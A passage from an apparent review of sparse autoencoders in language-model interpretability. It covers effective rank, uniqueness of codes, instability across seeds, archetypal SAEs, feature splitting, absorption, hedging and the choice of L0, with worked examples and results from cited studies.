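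Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Because the measure uses standard deviations rather than variances, directions with little variance still affect it considerably.

Wang and colleagues found that, across several model families, the outputs of attention blocks had an effective rank of about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99 per cent of the loss took 39.1 per cent of the principal components for the attention output and 96.9 per cent, or almost 4,000 components, for the residual stream. A fixed subspace is therefore a poor way to compress the residual stream, so there is more to gain from choosing different atoms for each activation. The researchers attribute the low rank of attention outputs largely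 to the matrix that combines the heads' outputs and compresses them into a smaller subspace.

Low rank also helps explain dead latents. Among published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents. Detectors that start in random directions lie partly outside the subspace where the activations vary, so they respond weakly, and latents that have already adapted can activate in their place. Wang and colleagues therefore projected the initial atoms onto the leading principal components and used the same vectors as detectors. Up to a point, starting the SAEs in a smaller subspace reduced both dead latents and reconstruction error, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation. The share of dead latents in an SAE with a million latents fell from 87 per cent to less than 1 per cent, although this result also relied on a different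 optimiser.

The number of dimensions in use also changes within a single text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that the estimated intrinsic dimension of activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B rose steadily with position in the sequence. They argue that the usual training loss treats tokens as independent and assumes each needs about the same number of latents, so an SAE may have too few latents for tokens later in a text. This problem is worst with a fixed k. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can use more latents on later tokens, but their loss doesn't account for earlier tokens.

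Much of an activation is predictable from earlier ones. Lubana and colleagues could account for up to 80 per cent of its variance with a weighted sum of the 500 preceding activations. Part of this is due to the number of vectors used, since 500 random directions would capture about 22 per cent of the variance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions if it were spread evenly. Lubana and colleagues then built a Temporal SAE, which uses attention to predict part of the code from the context and applies a sparse code only to the remainder. On web text it explained 79 per cent of the variance in Gemma's activations, the same as BatchTopK. The predictable part made up about 80 per cent of the code's total size but explained only 17 per cent of the variance on its own, compared with 66 per cent for the sparse part. This may be because the predictable part includes what all activations have in common, which adds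 to their length but not to their variance.

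## Does training find the network's own features?

A dictionary with low reconstruction error fits a layer's activations, but a different dictionary might fit them just as well. To claim that the atoms are the network's own features, one has to show that each activation has only one sparse code in this dictionary, that no other dictionary describes the activations as sparsely, and that the network computes with the dictionary's coefficients rather than with other quantities. Shi and colleagues call what an SAE learns a "latent" and reserve "feature" for the network's own, because a study of recovery has to establish that the two match.

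### When an activation has only one code

With the atoms from the earlier examples, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) has at least two exact codes, 3d₁ + d₂ and 2.25d₁ + 1.25d₃. Both use two atoms, so preferring codes with fewer atoms does not favor either one.

A classical condition rules this out. The mutual coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute dot product between any two of its atoms, when all atoms have length one. If an activation has an exact code with at most k active atoms, and

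μ < 1/(2k − 1)

then it has no other code with k or fewer. To see why, suppose there were two such codes. Subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k atoms that equals zero. Let w be the size of the largest weight in this sum. The dot product of the sum with that weight's atom consists of one term of size w and up to 2k − 1 other terms, each no larger than μw. If (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, the other terms are too small to cancel the first, so the sum cannot be zero. In the example μ is 0.8, while two active atoms would require a value below 1/3.

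Very wide dictionaries rarely meet this condition because their atoms have to overlap. For m atoms in d dimensions, μ cannot be smaller than √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). With 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this limit is about 0.019, so even the best possible arrangement would guarantee unique codes for at most 26 active atoms. If the atoms pointed in random directions, the closest of their 134 million pairs would have a dot product of about 0.12, which would reduce the guarantee to four active atoms. In a trained dictionary, a single pair with an absolute dot product of 1/3 or more, such as two dense latents with nearly opposite atoms, reduces it to one.

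One bad pair of atoms is enough to fail the condition, so a dictionary can fail it even if most codes are unambiguous. The restricted isometry property is less demanding. It requires every combination of a few atoms to have roughly the same length as its vector of coefficients. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which a proposed set of atoms has this property. It also proves that, under stronger conditions, the sparse codes are unique and minimising the L1 norm finds them exactly. Testing a large dictionary for the property directly is impractical because it requires checking every small set of atoms.

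### When the activations have only one dictionary

Even if every code is unique, a different dictionary might describe the same activations. For example, if two features always occur together in the same proportion, one atom along their sum works as well as two separate atoms. Michal Aharon and others proved that when features occur in enough different combinations, only one dictionary of a given size and sparsity fits the data exactly, apart from the order of its atoms.

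Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extended this to dictionaries of other sizes. They assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most K out of M features, and that the strengths within every set of K features vary freely somewhere in the data. They also require, of every dictionary they compare, that

‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most twice as many non-zero entries as the dictionary's codes, where γ is a fixed positive number. This is half of the restricted isometry property, and it ensures that different sparse codes give different activations. Under these assumptions, no dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K active atoms. Any dictionary with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K of them on some inputs. Peng and colleagues call the features in the original sum atomic.

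They illustrate the idea with a small vocabulary for describing a street. If a tree usually stands beside the sidewalk, the single word "sidewalktree" seems to save space. But describing a tree on its own requires combining it with a second word, "nosidewalk". The vocabulary is then as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and some of its descriptions are longer.

The theorem does not show that real activations are sums of this kind, and even if they are, an SAE might miss the atomic dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that recovery failed on synthetic data and interprets this as the gap between what sparse coding can recover in principle and what SAEs recover in practice.

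### A test with known features

Researchers can measure this gap if they make the features themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and used them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these features, with random positive strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct number of latents and average sparsity. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the nearest atom.

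In a version of the test where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had atoms with a similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features.

In the other version, which is closer to real SAEs, the most common features were active in about 6 per cent of samples and the rarest in about 3 per million. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. The explained variance was 0.71 for all four designs, so it did not show that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others.

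The bias towards common features comes from the loss, which averages squared error over samples. Here the features had similar strengths when active, so missing one added error roughly in proportion to its frequency. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent for almost 99 per cent. Learning the rest therefore reduces the loss very little, and an atom for a rare feature gets few training examples. A second atom for a common feature can reduce the loss more than an atom for a rare one.

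Frequency cannot explain why three designs failed when all features were equally common. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's fixed number of active latents allows fewer alternative solutions, but they did not test this explanation. TopK's success also shows that the coherence condition can be much stricter than necessary. The closest pair among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions has a dot product of about 0.5, so the condition guarantees nothing when more than one atom is active, yet TopK found nearly every feature with 20 active.

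The test may be harder than the real problem because more features were active at once. The number of active features was 20 per cent of the number of dimensions, compared with 3 to 14 per cent for the active latents in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B. But nobody knows how many features are really active in a language model. On the other hand, the artificial features occurred independently of one another, which the researchers expect to make recovery easier.

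### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Researchers have no list of a real network's true features to check a dictionary against, but they can train an SAE twice and see whether the two dictionaries match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed for the starting weights.

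The order of the latents is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired latents across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by detectors and matching by atoms both paired it with the same latent, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of latents met this standard. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different seeds, on average about 35 per cent of each SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

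Many of the unmatched latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it fired, but its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss patterns that another run finds. The overlap between runs shrank with more latents or a higher k and grew with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the network's features.

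A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, explains part of the disagreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each atom had a close match in the other runs. About 52 per cent of atoms were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, meaning they had a match in at most 5 per cent. The unstable share fell with more training but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

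Unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing a random set of unstable latents also damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than removing a set of stable ones, even though the unstable set was four times as large.

The unstable atoms changed from run to run but spanned much the same subspace. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 80 features in general positions and 20 features that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 reliably, but atoms for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe a plane about equally well, so each run learns a different set. The experiment shows that shared low-dimensional subspaces are enough to cause instability, but not that they cause all of it in real SAEs.

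Stability seems to reflect something the network has learned. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though automated interpretation still gave many latents high scores. But stability does not establish that a latent is a feature of the network. PCA finds almost the same components every time, and this does not prove that the network uses them. SAE designs also rank differently on stability than on other measures. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents on GPT-2, but their reconstructions were less accurate. TopK and BatchTopK were equally stable on GPT-2, but only TopK recovered the artificial features in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

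### Archetypal SAEs and the shared starting point

One proposed remedy for instability is to limit where the atoms can lie. In an archetypal SAE, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Archetypal SAE*, each atom is a weighted average of data points, as in archetypal analysis:

D = WA

In D = WA, the rows of A are activations or representative points such as k-means centres, and the rows of D are the atoms. Each row of W is non-negative and sums to one, so each atom is a weighted average of the rows of A. A relaxed version lets each atom move a short distance from its average.

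Fel and colleagues measured stability as the average cosine similarity between two dictionaries after the best one-to-one matching. Ordinary TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 activations scored about 0.5. Archetypal SAEs were as stable as older methods such as k-means, and the relaxed version kept the reconstruction accuracy of ordinary SAEs. Fel and colleagues attributed the improvement in stability to the limit on the atoms.

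In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute the stability of archetypal SAEs to their starting point instead. All the archetypal runs began with the same k-means centres as atoms, so their dictionaries were identical before training, while the ordinary SAEs began with different random atoms. To separate the two explanations, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same k-means start. In the table, distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between matched atoms, so lower values mean more stable dictionaries.

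| SAE and starting atoms | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, k-means | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, k-means | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAE with the k-means start was more stable and more accurate than the archetypal one. In another experiment, both kinds started from different random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from an atom to its nearest counterpart was about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal SAEs, so the limit on the atoms slowed convergence.

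Brzozowski and Chung also found that the measure can mislead when the activations have a large mean. Unless that mean is subtracted, all the k-means centres point in roughly the same direction from the origin. The average cosine similarity between different centres was 0.30 on DINOv2 and 0.36 on Pythia, and fell to about zero after centring. Dictionaries near the mean can therefore look similar even when their atoms represent different things. Fel and colleagues describe standardising the data, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

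The rebuttal tests only pictures of rabbits and one layer of a small language model, without a search over settings, so archetypal SAEs might do better under other conditions. But the original comparison gave only the archetypal SAEs the same starting point in every run, so it doesn't establish that the limit on the atoms causes stability. A fixed start is useful to someone who wants the same dictionary every time, but agreement between runs is evidence about the network only if the runs could have produced different dictionaries.

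### Do larger dictionaries recover more features?

Peng and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for why dictionaries differ. If the network has far more features than a small SAE has latents, the SAE can recover only some of those features. Their recovery principle predicts that it recovers the most common ones, and that larger SAEs recover these and some rarer ones.

Let p_i be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all the features after the m most common. A dictionary with m atoms recovers every feature for which

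p_i ≥ C T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so more features pass. The guarantee grows slowly, however. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−1.5), the guaranteed number grows only as the cube root of m, so 256 times as many latents guarantee about six times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

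Peng and colleagues tested the principle's three predictions with TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. They trained the SAEs on 90 million texts, using two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector.

**Many atoms in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.** In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73 per cent of atoms for Gemini and 69 per cent for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. More common latents were more likely to persist.

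**SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.** Across pairs of SAEs trained on five different selections of texts, 26 to 59 per cent of atoms matched. At most 15 per cent of principal components matched, and typically about 1 per cent, so similar data alone do not explain the overlap.

**Large SAEs should recover both broad and narrow features.** A broad latent can split into narrower ones as a dictionary grows, so a larger SAE could lose the broad feature. Researchers tested this by looking for latents that picked out known categories at several levels, such as places and biological species. On average, the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered the categories best at every level.

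These results are good evidence against the view that larger dictionaries merely divide activation space in new, arbitrary ways. They also fit the seed experiments, in which the unstable latents tended to be rare. But they do not show that the persistent atoms are features of the network, because structure in the texts could also make them persist. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that SAE dictionaries are incomplete and that their latents are not atomic. Peng and colleagues would expect both problems in dictionaries that are too small.

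The theory makes strong assumptions. The SAE must allow exactly the right number of active features, each of any two features must sometimes occur without the other, and training must bring the error within a constant factor of the best possible. A separate theorem allows narrow features that occur only together with a broad one. Korznikov and colleagues show that the assumption about training can fail. In their test with equally common features, the true features with the right coefficients would have given almost no error, but three of the four designs left about a third of the variance unexplained. The tests also cover only embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the residual streams of language models as a natural next case.

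### Adding an adjective to a noun

If latents correspond to independent features, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should activate new latents without switching off those for "shovel", because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this by placing up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel." They compared the latents active at the noun with and without the adjectives.

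Between 20 and 60 per cent of the original latents typically switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, but models of up to 27 billion parameters showed similar patterns. On artificial data with known features, wide enough SAEs had mostly kept the original latents when a second feature appeared, so the method does not always fail in this way. (An SAE with a fixed k has to drop a latent whenever it adds one.)

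This instability occurs within a single SAE across two related inputs, so comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds would not reveal it. One possible cause is absorption, in which a specific latent is active in place of a general one. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, lost latents at similar rates. At the noun, about 80 per cent of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers had pre-activations near zero, which suggests that their directions had become weaker there rather than strongly negative.

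The network itself may cause some of this loss. By a middle layer, attention has added information about "yellow" to the activation at "shovel", and the network may no longer need some of what it represented before. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network. Bolik and colleagues therefore do not treat every lost latent as an SAE error. But their result is evidence against reading the list of active latents as a list of the concepts in the text.

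### One thousand animals and fifty attributes

Even a unique and stable dictionary might not contain all the quantities a network uses. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of online posts, gives an example with 1,000 animals and 50 attributes such as size and furriness. The attribute directions span a 50-dimensional subspace, and each animal's direction is a weighted sum of them. Some circuits use the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants, while others use the attribute directions to predict whether an animal might trigger an allergy.

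The double counting in the earlier two-dimensional example illustrates the problem. Let d₁ be the direction for "furry", d₂ for "large" and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for "bear", and let the activation (1.2, 1.6) represent a bear. The network's circuits read all three dot products, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, but a dictionary that used them as coefficients would reconstruct twice the activation.

In the full example, the animals alone already account for the whole activation, and so do the attributes alone:

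x = Σ c_i f_i = Σ c′_j f′_j

Here f_i and c_i are the directions and strengths of the animals, and f′_j and c′_j are those of the attributes. A dictionary with all 1,050 directions can reconstruct x by halving every coefficient, but then no coefficient equals the value a circuit reads. A circuit that reads the elephant direction would get half its input from the elephant atom and the other half from the 50 attribute atoms. A better encoder would not help, because no set of coefficients can both match all the values that circuits read and reconstruct x.

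The sparse code for the bear, (0, 0, 2), still contains all the information, since the bear's size can be computed from it as 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The problem is therefore how simple the description is. With a dictionary of animals, a circuit that reads size has connections to all 1,000 atoms, although only a few are active on any one input. With a dictionary of attributes, a circuit that looks up facts about elephants has connections to all 50. The number of connections matters a lot to someone tracing circuits, but much less to someone who only wants to detect elephants.

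The difficulty remains under Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem. If each activation contains one animal, the animal dictionary uses one of its 1,000 atoms per activation, while the attribute dictionary may use all 50 of its atoms. The theorem allows a smaller dictionary that needs at least twice as many active atoms, so both dictionaries can reconstruct the activations exactly. Under the theorem, the animals would count as atomic, although the network also computes with the attributes.

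Commenters on the post objected that the attributes are the real units. They argued that the network cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes, so "elephant" is only a name for a common combination of them. Bushnaq replied that the combination is special because circuits read it. One could also describe the whole network in terms of its neurons, but that would not make the circuits understandable.

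Another objection was that sparse coding can find the right features even when the atoms outnumber the dimensions. It can do this only if the activation is a sparse sum of those features. In this example the attributes are not sparse, because an animal has some value for most of them, and adding the animals to the attributes counts the same content twice.

A third objection was that later training might teach the network a new attribute, such as the Scrabble score of an animal's name. New circuits might then read a slightly different combination for "elephant" than the old ones, and nothing would link the two. Bushnaq answered that ordinary feature directions can also shift during training, and that an interpretability method should show such differences instead of merging them. Giving each animal its own direction as well would meet some of these objections. Bushnaq expected the same problem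 to remain if circuits also read the attributes, but had not checked this.

The example shows that a network's features can all be linear and one-dimensional even when no dictionary has coefficients that match them. Nobody knows how often this happens in real networks. Bushnaq expects it to be common because there is little reason for different circuits to use the same set of directions. Bushnaq proposes first breaking the network's weights into simple circuits, then finding the directions that each circuit reads.

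## When does one atom stand for one concept?

A latent has two vectors, a detector that determines when it fires and an atom that it adds to the reconstruction. A label such as "starts with S" might fit only one of them. For one atom to stand for one concept, the latent should fire exactly when the concept is present, and the atom should point in that concept's direction alone. Bricken and colleagues also wanted the latent's effects on later layers to match the description of when it fires.

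Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. These examples don't show whether weaker firings have a different cause, or whether the concept also appears in texts where the latent doesn't fire. Precision is the share of a latent's firings where the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences where the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on 60 out of 100 words that begin with S, and on nothing else. All its top examples begin with S and its precision is 100 per cent, but its recall is only 60 per cent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out that even some of the more rigorous earlier studies measured only precision.

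### Splitting

As a dictionary grows, several latents for narrower concepts may replace one latent for a broad concept, which is known as splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* cites an early example from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. A latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three latents in a larger dictionary. These three latents responded to letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

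Chanin and colleagues measured splitting on a task with clear right answers, naming the first letter of a word. They trained classifiers that could use only k latents of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, and counted a split if allowing one more latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L in one SAE, the second latent added about 0.08, because one latent fired on lowercase "l" and the other on capital "L". *SAEBench* (2025) and *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical design, measure splitting the same way.

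A split like this does little harm, since a user can treat the two latents as one. Splitting matters more when the general latent disappears. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. Each atom still contains the punctuation direction, but no latent stands for punctuation in general. A concept that takes up several dimensions can also cause splitting. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can split a feature and still score well on the usual evaluations.

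### Absorption

In absorption, the general latent survives but stops firing in some cases where its concept is present. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) the direction for the word "short". Most S words have the activation (1, 0), while "short" has both properties and so has the activation (1, 1). Two dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly:

| Atoms | Code for other S words | Code for "short" | L1 norm for "short" |
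|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

The second dictionary uses one active latent for "short" instead of two, so its sparsity penalty is lower. But its "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", even though the word starts with S.

Each latent's detector now differs from its atom. The first latent's atom is still (1, 0), but its detector has to be something like (1, −1), which gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". The second latent's detector responds only to "short", but its atom includes both properties.

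Absorption can also be partial. If the second atom points along (δ, 1), with δ between zero and one, the coefficients for "short" add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This sum falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises, so even a small penalty pushes training towards absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the merged atom, so their sum falls to 1 instead of 1.41.

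The example depends on a hierarchy, because "short" never occurs without its first letter. In a test with four perpendicular features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when a specific feature occurred only together with a general one. Absorption was weaker when the specific feature occurred alone 5 per cent of the time, but the general latent's coefficient still fell from 1 to 0.67 when both features were present. A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption, although it has no L1 penalty.

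Chanin and colleagues found a real case like this example in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent identified words beginning with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", even though a linear classifier could recover the first letter from the activation and the model could output it. Another latent activated on variants of "short". Its atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its coefficient was about five times as large as the main latent's, so it contributed about as much in that direction.

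Setting the "short" latent to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's atom, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent carried letter information and that the model used it.

They then counted similar cases in hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in every SAE they tested, more often in wider and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues observed how absorption develops as dictionaries get wider, using a small model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words and names, including "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the corresponding latent for female words and names no longer fired on it.

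The reported rates are probably too low, because the count requires the main latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate. The count also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to another token. *SAEBench* avoids this problem by measuring how much each latent contributes in the classifier's direction. First letters are also an unusual kind of concept, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the test to families of related concepts.

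### When is one shared atom cheaper?

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold for absorption, but they use the word for almost the opposite outcome, in which one atom for a general concept replaces the atoms for its members. Suppose "fruit" has the direction v, and each particular fruit has the direction v + αr_i, where the r_i are perpendicular to v and to one another. If k fruits are active, the activation is

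x = kv + α Σ r_i

With one atom per fruit, the error is zero and the penalty is λk. With a single atom for "fruit", the penalty is λ and the error is α²k. The shared atom is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active fruits and about 0.31 for five. With only one active fruit, using the shared atom never gives a lower loss.

In 30 artificial settings, the threshold was accurate to within about 5 per cent. However, this test compared the same two strategies by calculation, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs, which are a better test, switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept an atom for the general concept alongside atoms for the differences.

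The results on a real model, Pythia-160M, are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction that how often a family's members shared the same strongest latent would correlate with the threshold at −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41, which they traced largely to family size. They then developed a new measure, which compares how closely the SAE's atoms match the general direction and the members' directions. On held-out word families, this measure had correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers, in line with the theory.

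The second result deserves some weight because the researchers fixed the measure before testing the new families. But they estimated the threshold from the size of each family, not from the number of members active at once. They also tried to rule out hedging by showing that detectors and atoms were closely aligned, but hedging affects both vectors in the same way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't explain why a "starts with S" latent misses "short". In the two-direction example, that kind of absorption has no minimum penalty.

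### Is there a canonical dictionary?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether larger dictionaries only split the latents of smaller ones. If they did, one could choose a level of detail and ignore the rest. The test, called stitching, moves latents between SAEs of different sizes. If adding a latent from a larger SAE lowers a smaller one's error, the latent brings new information. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice, so the researchers swap the overlapping latents instead.

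*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method called stitching. The SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 latents and were trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so a latent counted as new if its atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller SAE. In one SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents were new compared with the SAE half its size. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 where this latent fired and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error differed by about half as much, at 2.52 and 2.23. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, not just less detailed.

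Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents from the smaller SAEs, as if they combined them. Training for sparsity favours such combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six atoms, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active atoms to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine atoms, one for each pair, needs only one. This is true even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

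To look for combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the atoms of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active per atom. It divided an "Einstein" atom into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. Given the descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

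The researchers conclude that larger dictionaries do not converge on indivisible units, and they recommend choosing a size to suit the task. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the atoms, so the parts omit much of what the atoms contain. Absorption could also produce some of these parts, because an atom that has absorbed a first letter contains that letter's direction. A direction that can be divided may still be a unit for the network, as in Bushnaq's example of circuits that read both animals and their attributes. The stitching result is easier to reconcile with a true set of features, since many atoms reappear at every larger width.

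### Hedging

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features.

Suppose the dictionary in the "short" example has only one atom. Let 30 per cent of activations be (1, 0), 10 per cent be (1, 1) and the rest be zero, and ignore the constant vector b. The atom (1, 0) misses the second coordinate of every (1, 1), so its average squared error is 0.1. The atom (0.96, 0.29), which mixes the two coordinates, has a lower average squared error of 0.07. Both atoms fire on the same inputs, so limiting the number of active latents does not prevent the mixture.

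Hedging can also occur between correlated features that don't form a hierarchy. The atom for one feature includes a negative component of the other if the two are negatively correlated, and a positive component if they are positively correlated. A strong L1 penalty can prevent the positive component, because the mixed latent would fire more often. In the tests with correlated features, an SAE with a latent for each feature recovered both.

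| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Sparsity | Squared error |
| Relation between features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Latents | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Effect on the general latent | Detector changes, atom stays correct | Detector and atom both change |
| Gets worse as the dictionary | Grows | Shrinks |

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If the old atoms had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, the extra training should remove those parts from the old atoms. The researchers therefore measured how far the old atoms shifted within the span of the new ones, compared with the copy, and subtracted the shift expected for random directions.

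On Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell sharply as the width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an attribute used in those links and in links to other files. The researchers did not test wider dictionaries or larger models.

### Choosing L0

An SAE can have enough latents and still mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with 50 perpendicular features, of which 11 were active on average. A BatchTopK SAE learned all 50 features when its L0 was 11, but every latent was a mixture of features when its L0 was 5.

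The reason is again squared error. A correct dictionary that may use only five atoms leaves out about six features, while atoms that mix in correlated features recover part of what is missing. The mixed dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum, so gradient descent moves away from it. This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which is to plot error against L0 and prefer the SAE with lower error.

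An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct. Training could recover from an L0 that started too high and was lowered to 11, but it could not fully recover from one that started too low.

The true L0 is unknown for real models, so the researchers propose measuring the average overlap between atoms. Mixing the same features into many atoms makes the atoms more similar, and in the artificial test the overlap was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best at an L0 near 200, across more than 100 tasks. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

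This is a good reason to distrust very sparse dictionaries, but 200 is not a general target. The overlap barely changes over a wide range of L0 in one Gemma layer, so the measure is more useful for ruling out low values than for finding the best one. In the first-letter study, single latents identified letters best with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z were identified best at the lowest L0. A single L0 may therefore be too low for some latents and too high for others.

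The right L0 is also not enough, since most designs in Korznikov and colleagues' test had it and still failed. That test had far more features than dimensions, whereas here there were 50 features in 100 dimensions.

### Matryoshka SAEs

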